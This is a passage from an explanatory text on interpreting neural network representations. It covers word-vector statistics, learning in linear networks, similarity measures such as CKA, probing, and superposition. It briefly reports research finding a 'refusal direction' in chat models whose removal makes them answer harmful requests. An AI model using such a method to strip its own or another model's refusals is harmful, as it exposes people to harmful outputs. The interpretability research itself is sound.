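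Finch and Chater next replaced every word with a code for its class and clustered short sequences of codes. This made the counts more reliable, because one pair of codes covers 12,000 pairs of words if one class has 20 words and the other has 600. Sequences such as "determiner, noun" and "determiner, adjective, noun" grouped together, much as linguists group them as noun phrases. The method also helped with words that can be a noun or a verb, since these behaved like nouns after a determiner and like verbs before an object pronoun.

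They also built a neural version with a simple learning rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. When they gave a small network the neighbours of each letter and allowed it two clusters, it separated vowels from consonants exactly. NETtalk's tree had divided pairings of letters and sounds the same way. The order of letters in ordinary text therefore contains much of that distinction, without any information about pronunciation.

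Newsgroup text is very different from Elman's artificial sentences, which had a 29-word vocabulary, so similar groups in the two trees are only indirect evidence about his network. Finch and Chater report a closer comparison, in which Chater and Conkey applied both methods to the same sentences and found that counts of neighbouring words in the training text gave clusters as good as those from the network's hidden vectors. Finch and Chater therefore questioned how much the network contributed to the statistical analysis. They also expected networks like Elman's to learn too slowly for realistic language, but much larger language models have since disproved this.

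The result does not depend on newsgroups either. In 1998 Redington, Chater and Finch applied a similar analysis to adult speech from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children, and found the analysis highly informative about word classes.

### Thornton's inference

Thornton concluded that analyses like Elman's primarily describe the environment in which a network learned, not the network. On this view, Clark's fully interpreted cluster analysis would be a theory of the training text. Thornton thought this was worrying for anyone who hoped to explain concepts through the design of networks. He also found some hope in it, because many of our categories might leave statistical traces that a learner could find. He acknowledged that his evidence came from one domain, language, and mainly one kind of network.

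The evidence strongly supports part of Elman's conclusion. His input code made all words equally different from one another, so the division into nouns and verbs must have come from word order. Counting which words appear next to each other gives a similar division without a neural network.

The training data don't always determine the clusters. The two hand-built networks for exclusive-or give the same answers, but their hidden layers join different pairs of inputs. No analysis of the four examples could show which pair a given network will join, so these clusters describe the network.

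Training data also contain many more regularities than a network learns. Hinton's six units for people didn't encode a person's sex because the task didn't require it. Even if every distinction in a tree of hidden vectors comes from the data, we can still learn about the network and its task from which ones appear.

Thornton may even have given training too much credit. In an untrained network of Elman's design with small random weights, the hidden vector just before a word depends mainly on the previous word. Averaging these vectors over every occurrence of "dog" gives an average over the words that come before "dog", weighted by how often each one does. Two words that follow the same words equally often therefore get the same average. Chater and Conkey got clearer trees when they averaged by the word to be predicted, but this averaging reflects which words come before each word even without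 training. To see what training added, one would have to repeat the analysis with random weights.

The origin of a cluster also doesn't show whether the network uses it. A table of word counts separates nouns from verbs without using the distinction, so a match between its cluster tree and the network's is no evidence that the network's predictions depend on that distinction.

### Word vectors as compressed counts

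Thornton had only a resemblance between trees to go on. For some simple models, researchers have since calculated the vectors from the counts.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a method that gives every word a vector by training on pairs of words that occur near each other. In its most common version, each word has one vector as a target and another as context. For each pair that occurs in the text, training raises the dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) of one word's target vector and the other's context vector. It also draws k random pairs for every real one and lowers their dot products.

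Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 what this procedure aims at. Take one target word and one context word, with dot product x. Let N be the number of times they occur together and E the number expected by chance. The part of the error that depends on this pair is

−N ln σ(x) − kE ln σ(−x)

where σ is the sigmoid. Setting the slope to zero gives Nσ(−x) = kEσ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals eˣ, the best dot product is

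x = ln(N/E) − ln k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if they do so four times as often. The second term is the same for every pair. Word2vec therefore factorises a table of PMI values, meaning it fits two sets of vectors so that their dot products reproduce the table.

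The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair. In practice they have a few hundred, so the fit is approximate and depends on the training method. Levy and Goldberg also factorised a similar table directly. The resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity tests but worse on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". They suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives more weight to frequent pairs. The counts explain most, but not quite all, of the geometry of these vectors.

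### A hidden layer that can be solved exactly

Word2vec has no hidden layer of the kind in Elman's network. In 2019 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published an exact theory for a network with a hidden layer of linear units. Such a network can compute no more than a single layer could, but its learning is still interesting because the output depends on the product of two sets of weights that change together.

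A small example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input unit, and the network has to output which of seven properties the item has. All four items grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The theory begins with the correlations between inputs and outputs, which here amount to the table of items and properties. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into separate patterns. Each pattern links a contrast among the items to a set of properties, and its singular value, s, measures its strength. If training starts from small weights, the strength of each pattern in the network grows as

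a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is its starting strength and τ sets the unit of time. The strength stays near zero at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong patterns come first. With a₀ = 0.001, the four patterns reach half their final strength at these times:

| Pattern | Singular value | Half learned at (in units of τ) |
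|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.5 |

The same quantities give the distances between hidden vectors. At time 2.5, the canary is 0.51 from the salmon and 1.21 from the oak. By the end of training, these distances are 1.41 and 1.65. A cluster tree would have an animal branch and a plant branch throughout this period, and we can calculate its distances before training the network. Saxe and colleagues compared this order of learning with child development, in which broad distinctions also tend to come before fine ones.

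The theory does not determine the activations of individual units. Rotating all the hidden vectors and the output weights together changes every unit's activations but leaves the network's outputs and the distances between hidden vectors unchanged. This fits what Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found when they compared several trained versions of NETtalk.

In this model, Thornton's conclusion depends on small starting weights, because many other hidden layers produce the same outputs. Suppose we stretch the final hidden layer threefold along the direction that separates canary from salmon, and divide the output weights along that direction by three. The outputs stay exactly the same, but the canary and the salmon are now 4.24 apart and each is 2.59 from the oak and the rose, so the cluster tree no longer has an animal branch. Training from small weights avoids solutions like this, while training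 from large random weights may not.

No comparable formula covers nonlinear networks in general. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count deep linear networks among several signs that a broader theory is emerging in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect the theory to predict coarse statistics of training and hidden representations without describing every weight.

### Circles and trees in language models

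Researchers have found simple shapes in the activation vectors of large language models. The vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, for example, and those for historical years lie along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains these shapes by how often words occur near each other.

The analysis starts from an earlier result about models similar to word2vec. Let r be the number of times two words occur together divided by the number expected by chance. The models learn from a table whose entries are 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is close to PMI when r is near 1. The main components of the word vectors are the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table.

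Four seasons are enough to show how a circle arises. Suppose the table entry, using invented numbers, is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The entries depend only on how far apart two seasons are, so moving every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged. Apart from the eigenvector with equal values for all four seasons, the two strongest are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 0.8. After scaling, they place spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). These points form a square, and twelve months form a twelve-sided figure that looks like a circle.

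The seasons have one more eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of only 0.2. It places successive seasons alternately slightly above and below the plane of the square. Longer series have several such ripples. Years don't return to their starting point, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. Places vary in two dimensions, and their main components change slowly across the map.

Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions fit both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of language models well. They then took a table of how often 25,000 words occur together and deleted every entry that linked one month to another. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August",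 and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while number words such as "one" and "two" did not help. So the counts for pairs of months predict the circle well, but the circle doesn't depend on them.

Trees of concepts have a similar explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) measures the distance between two words by counting the links between them in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words that were closer in the database occurred together more often, and in a curve fitted for organisms, the table entry fell by a factor of about 3.4 with each link. Nava and Wyart proved that if entries decline with distance in a regular binary tree, then among the components that divide its branches, the strongest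 separate the broadest branches. In their example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. This order is the same as in the linear network with the canary and the oak.

They tested this on trees of 15 words, drawing up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The main components of the word vectors matched the prediction much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The same was true of Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. But the vectors from Gemma were the weights of its output units, one list for each word, not the activations of a hidden layer. They also left out words with several meanings. The test is therefore weak evidence of what the hidden layers do with a word in a sentence.

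Nava and Wyart were responding to Kiho Park and colleagues, who had argued that similar geometry arises because it is useful. If the direction for "bird" is at right angles to the direction for "animal", a model can change a bird into a fish without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they calculated from their fitted curve alone. They concluded that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

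Their calculation shows that right angles are not enough evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, but it doesn't rule out that a language model uses them. A shape could begin as a by-product of word counts and still become part of a calculation. Karkada and colleagues treat the origin of a shape and its use as separate research problems, and they cite studies in which language models used circular representations for arithmetic and curved ones to decide where to break a line.

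Work on the geometry of meaning usually ties it to counts of nearby words, but these may not explain every case. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when such geometry can emerge without these counts, and how it changes relative to neural collapse, a late stage of training in which all inputs with the same correct answer end up with nearly the same vector.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extended the statistical approach to the layers inside a model. It reports that averages over a whole body of text are enough to predict how each word's average vector changes from layer to layer and how early training proceeds. Elman's tree also used an average vector for each word.

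Such averages can't show how a model adjusts a word to its context. Karkada and colleagues give "May" as an example. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the vectors for the twelve months move closer to forming a circle from one layer to the next. Their theory gives "May" a single vector, so it cannot explain this change.

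## Comparing hidden layers between networks and decoding them, from 1992

When two networks learn the same task, their hidden units rarely correspond one to one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found this with NETtalk, so they compared cluster trees instead of individual units. A more exact comparison requires a numerical score for how similar two hidden layers are, and a reason to believe that a high score means the layers represent the same things. Philosophers were already arguing about the second point in the early 1990s.

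### Fodor and Lepore's objection

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the position of an activation vector captures its meaning, so two concepts are similar if their vectors are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that comparing vectors this way makes sense only within one network. A layer of three units produces lists of three numbers, and there is no distance between a list of three numbers and a list of five. Layers of equal size are no easier to compare, because the same vector can mean different things in each. In solution A to XOR, the vector (1, 0) stands for "exactly one input is on", while in solution B it stands for "only the first input is on".

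Two networks seem to share a space only if their dimensions have the same meanings. So anyone who explains sameness of meaning by appeal to a shared space must already know which dimensions mean the same. Fodor and Lepore called this "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

Fodor and Lepore also objected to holism, the view that the meaning of each thought depends on the meanings of all the others. If a vector gets its meaning from its position relative to every other vector, what a person means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb". Any two people differ in some of their concepts, so they would never mean quite the same thing by any word. They argued that this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

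### Comparing distances instead of units

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, agreed that a vector gets its meaning from its relations to other vectors, but denied that nobody can compare those relations between networks. Their method, which they published at greater length in 2000, has three steps:

1. Run the same m inputs through both networks and record the hidden vectors.
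2. In each network, compute the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors. This gives a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations and lies between −1 and 1.

The layers can have different numbers of units, because each layer's list of distances has one entry for each pair of inputs. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the vectors in a layer doesn't change the distances, and multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. The researcher has to know which input produced each vector but needn't know what any unit stands for.

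Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They had measurements of each sample at many wavelengths of light. They coded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different senses. The first code used 12 of the measurements as numbers between 0 and 1. The second wrote each of the 12 as an eight-digit binary number, and the third spread each measurement over five input units. The fourth used only each sample's number, from 001 to 627, with one input unit for each digit. The samples were numbered in an order that grouped them by colour.

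They trained five networks with three hidden units on each code. Networks with the same code but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different codes were still above 0.8 for the three codes based on measurements. A second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another when they used the same code. For the networks that received measurements, the correlation between hidden vectors and input patterns averaged only 0.232, so the hidden layers had not just copied the distances between inputs.

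This answers part of the objection, because it shows that layers of different sizes can have nearly the same pattern of distances. The evidence about different senses is weaker, because the three codes based on measurements were already similar before any training. Two of them had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and each had a correlation of about 0.6 with the third, the binary code. The code for the numbered samples was a harder test because it had almost no correlation with the others, and the hidden layers agreed less. In the second experiment the correlation was only about 0.3, probably because of shorter training, Laakso and Cottrell thought.

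The shared colour labels could also produce much of the similarity. If two networks each gathered each colour into its own tight group, with the five groups equally far apart, the correlation between the networks would be nearly 1 no matter how different their inputs were.

Churchland adopted the method in 1998 and gave up the idea that each unit contributes one element of meaning. Fodor and Lepore objected in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that two meanings can't be similar unless it is possible for two meanings to be the same. The method allows for sameness, since two layers could have a correlation of exactly 1, but in practice this will hardly ever happen. Fodor and Lepore also argued that an extra unit adds an extra dimension of meaning, so layers of different sizes can't share any contents. This assumes that units are the dimensions of meaning, which Laakso and Cottrell's method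 does not require.

Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a more difficult problem in 2003. If two people know very different things about their grandmothers, their concepts of a grandmother will lie at different distances from their other concepts. A low correlation between the two sets of distances would then suggest that they mean different things by the word, even if they understand each other.

### Clusters as carriers of content

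Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, thought the debate needed to be clearer about what in a network carries content. He proposed that clusters of vectors do, rather than single activations or individual vectors. A cluster stands for a property that its inputs share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and that matters for the task. In NETtalk, for example, one cluster would stand for vowels and another for consonants.

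His main argument is that clusters can explain why a trained network often gives the right answer for an input outside its training set, even though the exact hidden vector has never occurred before. If that vector falls in an existing cluster, the later layers process it much as they processed the training inputs in that cluster. If the new input also has the property those inputs share, we can explain why the answer is right. The account also allows for mistakes, because an input without the property may land in the cluster.

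On this view, Laakso and Cottrell's test is stricter than it needs to be. Two networks might both have a cluster for each of the five colours, with red next to purple in one and next to green in the other. The distances between clusters would not match well across the two networks, but the clusters would have the same contents. This partly answers Calvo Garzón, since two people's concepts could have the same content without having the same neighbours.

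Shea's account suits networks that sort inputs into classes. It explains less about how a language model represents the months, which lie around a circle instead of forming separate groups. The argument from new inputs doesn't apply to the XOR networks, because they have only four possible inputs.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when comparing artificial networks with brains. Each measurement in a brain scan covers a small block of tissue containing many cells, and nobody knows which unit of a model should correspond to which block. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities instead. Each table has a row and a column for every stimulus, and each entry measures how much the responses to two stimuli differ. A researcher can make one table from a brain and another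 from a model, then correlate their entries.

A common choice for the entry is 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. It is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together across the units, and 2 if one rises wherever the other falls. Unlike straight-line distance, this measure doesn't change if every activation in one pattern doubles. But it can change if we rotate the activation space, because it depends on each pattern's average over the units. Researchers using the same method with different dissimilarity measures may therefore get different results.

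Kriegeskorte, Kiani, Bandettini and colleagues used the method to compare monkeys with humans, and cited Laakso and Cottrell among the earlier studies of this kind. Their data were responses to the same 92 pictures, recorded from 674 cells in two monkeys and in brain scans of four people, all in a region that responds to objects. No cell could be paired with a block of tissue in a scan, but the monkey and human tables had a correlation of 0.49. In both species, animate things such as faces and bodies formed one cluster and inanimate things formed another.

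The tables of two systems can correlate highly even if the systems respond to different properties. Suppose four objects have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 and brightnesses 1, 2, 3 and 4, in the same order. A system that encodes only size and one that encodes only brightness will produce identical tables. The tables will differ only if the sample includes an object whose size and brightness do not match, such as a small bright one. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring mechanism from similarity could explain why studies disagree about how closely image networks resemble primate visual systems.

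In *The topology of representational geometry* (2025), Brown and Farivar made a different criticism, arguing that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair cannot capture the shape of a set of vectors. They turned to computational topology, which studies features such as loops and holes. One method joins all points closer than some limit, then gradually raises the limit. The four seasons in the previous section form a square with sides of length 0.89 and diagonals of 1.26. A loop therefore appears when the limit reaches 0.89 and fills in at 1.26, whereas four points in a straight line never form a loop.

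### Canonical correlation and CKA

In 2017 Maithra Raghu and colleagues compared hidden layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer, chosen so that the two sums have the highest possible correlation over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations can serve as a similarity score. Raghu and colleagues first discarded directions with very little variance, because CCA would otherwise give noise as much weight as anything else. They also found that layers near the input settle into their final form earlier in training than layers near the output.

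Because CCA allows any weights, its score stays the same under every reversible linear change of coordinates, such as rotating a layer's activation space, stretching it along one direction or slanting its axes. Simon Kornblith and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this is a serious weakness with small samples. If both layers have at least as many units as the sample has inputs, the weighted sums can usually fit any list of values, and the score will be perfect even if the activations are random numbers.

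They recommended centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let X be a table of activations for one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. Let Y be the same kind of table for the other layer. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry in the table YᵀX is the covariance between one unit from X and one from Y, multiplied by the number of inputs. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if no unit in one layer covaries with any unit in the other, and 1 if the layers match exactly after rotation and rescaling. The same formula also compares the dot products between inputs in the two layers, so CKA is closely related to representational similarity analysis.

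Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only about 15% at best with the measures based on CCA. This is good evidence that CKA detects similarities that training reliably produces, although it doesn't show that those similarities matter for the output.

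### The two XOR networks compared

The two solutions to XOR are small enough to compare by hand. These are the squared distances between their hidden vectors:

| Pair of inputs | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 1 in both columns. Wherever one network is above its mean, the other is below by the same amount, so the correlation is exactly −1. (With plain distances, which Laakso and Cottrell used, it is −0.79.)

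For CKA, the four entries of YᵀX are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and their squares add up to 0.25. For solution A, XᵀX has entries of 0.75 twice and 0.25 twice, so their squares add up to 1.25. For solution B, YᵀY has entries of 0.75 twice and −0.25 twice, so their squares also add up to 1.25. Linear CKA is therefore 0.25/(√1.25 × √1.25) = 0.2.

CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0. The correlation of 1 comes from the answer to XOR, which is the difference between the two hidden activations in solution A and their sum in solution B. The correlation of 0 is between the remaining directions. CKA is low because it weights directions by their variance, and the answer accounts for only a third of the variance in each network.

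The ReLU network that Jurafsky and Martin describe, with hidden vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), is much closer to solution A. Its squared distances correlate at 0.92 with those of A, and CKA is also 0.92. All three networks compute XOR, so a low score can show that two networks use different codes, but not that they compute different functions.

The measures also differ in which changes to a layer affect them:

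| Change to one layer | Correlation of distances | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units or rotate the space | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every activation by 3 | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretch the space along one direction | Usually changes | Same | Usually changes |

The canary and oak network from the previous section illustrates the last row. Its original and stretched hidden layers produce the same outputs, and every canonical correlation between them is 1, but their linear CKA is only 0.63.

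CCA is the better measure of what a later layer could extract with weighted sums, provided there are plenty of inputs. But Kornblith and colleagues argued that training depends on the variance along each direction. A network learns faster along directions with large variance, so a measure that ignores variance leaves out something about how the network learned.

### Decoding a property with a probe

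Researchers can find that two layers are very similar without knowing what either represents. To test whether a layer contains information about a particular property, they train a probe, usually a simple classifier that takes the layer's activation vectors as input, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe for parts of speech. Given a language model's vectors for "The cat meows for dinner", it should label the words determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun.

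The simplest probe is a linear one, which compares weighted sums of activations. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes on every layer of several image networks and found that the correct class generally became easier to decode with depth. The deeper layers can't have had more information about the image, because they compute everything from the layers before them, but they had it in a form that was easier for a linear probe to use. Similarly, no linear probe can read the answer to XOR from the two inputs, but one can read it from the hidden layer of solution A or B.

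Researchers have also compared probes across layers to study the order of processing. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, probes were most accurate for simple surface properties in the early layers, for grammar in later ones and for meaning later still. Some took this as evidence that BERT processes a sentence in the same order as older language programs, which passed results from one stage to the next. The pattern shows where each property is easiest to decode, which may not be where the model computes or uses it.

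Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Davies and Khakzar describe an argument for linear probes based on the last hidden layer, where a classifier must make its classes linearly separable to answer correctly. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, which may encode information in a form that only a nonlinear probe can decode. But a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Davies and Khakzar's extreme example is a language model that learns to write captions from the vectors of a fixed image network. We could call the language model a probe, but its fluent captions depend heavily on the language model itself and don't show that the image network represents English sentences.

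### Control tasks

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. "Cat" might always have label 7 and "dog" label 31. The activation vectors can't contain these labels as a linguistic property, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and they defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

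They applied this to parts of speech in the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second learns random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an organised way. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, so a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a control.

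High selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the property. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested this in 2021 on networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They built training sets in which a property such as verb tense never varied, so it could not help with the decision. After training, probes could still decode the property from the networks' sentence vectors. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. In experiments with artificial data, probes decoded a property well above chance even when it varied at random, unrelated to the answer.

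In solution A to XOR, a probe can detect a property by using a direction that doesn't affect the output. For example, a probe with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 detects the input 11 perfectly. Adding the same amount to both hidden activations changes the probe's sum, and may change its answer, but doesn't change the output unit's sum, because that unit's weights are 1 and −1. Another perfect probe for 11 uses only hidden unit 2, and turning that unit off changes the network's output for 11 from 0 to 1. The two probes are equally accurate, so only an intervention (a deliberate change to the activations) can show which direction affects the output.

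We learn more about a network when no probe can decode a property from its hidden layer than when one can. Solution B gives the inputs 00 and 11 the same hidden vector, so its output cannot depend on which of the two it received. In a large network, though, a probe may fail only because it is too simple or has too few training examples.

### Do large models converge?

Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned the same five colour categories. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola claimed much more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

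Huh and colleagues compared two models by finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in both and counting how many appeared on both lists. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than those that did poorly were. To compare image models with language models, they gave pictures to the image models and the pictures' captions to the language models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models.

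The highest agreement between the two kinds of model was about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would share about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain. Both readings fit the upward trend they found, but that trend doesn't show that the models will end up with the same representation.

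Huh and colleagues explain convergence by extending the previous section's analysis of word2vec from words to events in the world. As with word2vec, an ideal model that learns which observations occur together has dot products equal to the pointwise mutual information of the events, up to a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, such a model trained on pictures will learn the same table of values as one trained on descriptions. The researchers illustrated this with colours. The arrangement of colours in human perception roughly matched both the arrangement calculated from neighbouring pixels in photographs and the one in a language model.

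Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs and leaves out most of what each one shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and expected convergence to be limited where different kinds of data carry different information. They also noted that researchers favour similar model designs, which could make the models more alike for reasons that have little to do with the world.

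The score also depends on how many similar items the sample contains. If a set of 1,000 pictures has only a few dogs, two models can agree on a dog's nearest neighbours by separating dogs from everything else. Among a million pictures, the ten nearest neighbours may all be dogs of the same breed in similar poses, so the models would have to agree on much finer details. A score on a small sample is therefore better evidence about broad categories than about representations as a whole.

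In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris studied models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. Their method learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without being given any passage's vector in both. Laakso and Cottrell's method requires knowing which vectors belong to the same input, whereas this one finds the correspondence from the arrangement of the vectors alone. For some pairs of models, the average cosine of the angle between the translated vector and the correct one was as high as 0.92. This is strong evidence that text models share structure, but weaker evidence that they have all found the structure of the world, because they learn from large and similar collections of text.

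In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. If two layers of 1,000 units contain only unrelated random numbers, linear CKA between them is about 0.91 for a sample of 100 inputs and about 0.09 for 10,000. Larger models tend to have wider layers, so their scores on a fixed sample can rise even if their representations are no more alike. Deeper models can also score higher by chance if researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers.

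Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model, so that each vector was paired with the wrong input, and recomputing the score many times. This shows how high the score can get when the pairing carries no information. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry, such as CKA, disappeared. The near neighbours of an item still matched between models trained on images and models trained on text, but the distances between those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models are converging on shared neighbourhoods and not on a shared geometry.

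## Describing an activation vector as a sum of meaningful parts, from 2013

A similarity score compares how two layers arrange many inputs, but it doesn't show what any one activation vector represents. Researchers have therefore tried to split the vector into parts with separate meanings. In many networks, the most obvious parts, the activations of single units, are hard to interpret.

### Why single units are hard to interpret

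In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked at the pictures that most strongly activated a given unit in an image network. The pictures usually had something in common, such as white flowers. The researchers then replaced the unit with a random direction, which is a sum of all the units' activations with random weights. The pictures with the highest sums also had something in common, such as brown dogs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole and not to its individual units. However, their evidence was a person's impression of a few pictures, and people easily find something in common among similar-looking pictures.

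David Bau and colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2017. They used pictures in which people had labelled the objects, parts, materials and colours, and counted how many of these concepts matched the image regions that activated at least one unit. They then rotated the activation space at random and counted again. A rotation loses no information, but far fewer concepts matched a unit afterwards, so the original units of this network were more meaningful than random directions.

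Whether individual units have a special role depends partly on where they are in the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. This gives the axes of that layer's activation space a role that other directions lack. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. No such function acts separately on the entries of this total, so there is no reason to expect its axes to have meanings.

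Even units with a function of their own often respond to unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If this unit is active, we can't tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car without looking at other units.

### Directions as features

The linear representation hypothesis keeps the idea of separate parts but identifies them with directions instead of units. It holds that an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

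h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature for the current input. A researcher can estimate a feature's strength from the dot product of h with φ, and change it by adding a multiple of φ to h. If the hypothesis is right, this intervention should change the network's behaviour in a way that fits the feature's meaning.

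In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in several chat models that affects whether they refuse a request. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Barez and colleagues point out that other structures may also influence this behaviour, so these results don't show that the direction is the only way a model represents refusal.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that some features are directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. Linear probes and interventions support the weak version, but they can't establish the strong one because they are designed to find directions.

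### More features than units

A layer with 1,000 units can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model probably needs to represent many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent them with directions that are not quite at right angles. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. The features' directions can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The next layer reads off each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with 0.

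| Active features | Activation vector | Strengths read off for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The code is perfect when only one feature is active and useless when all three are. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, an active feature overlaps with another only 2% of the time, compared with 75% if each is active half the time. Both units are also polysemantic, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two.

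Larger layers can fit many more nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions have a typical dot product of about 0.03. If 20 features are active with a strength of 1, together they typically shift the reading of another feature by about 0.14. The same kind of interference limits how many patterns a Hopfield network can store.

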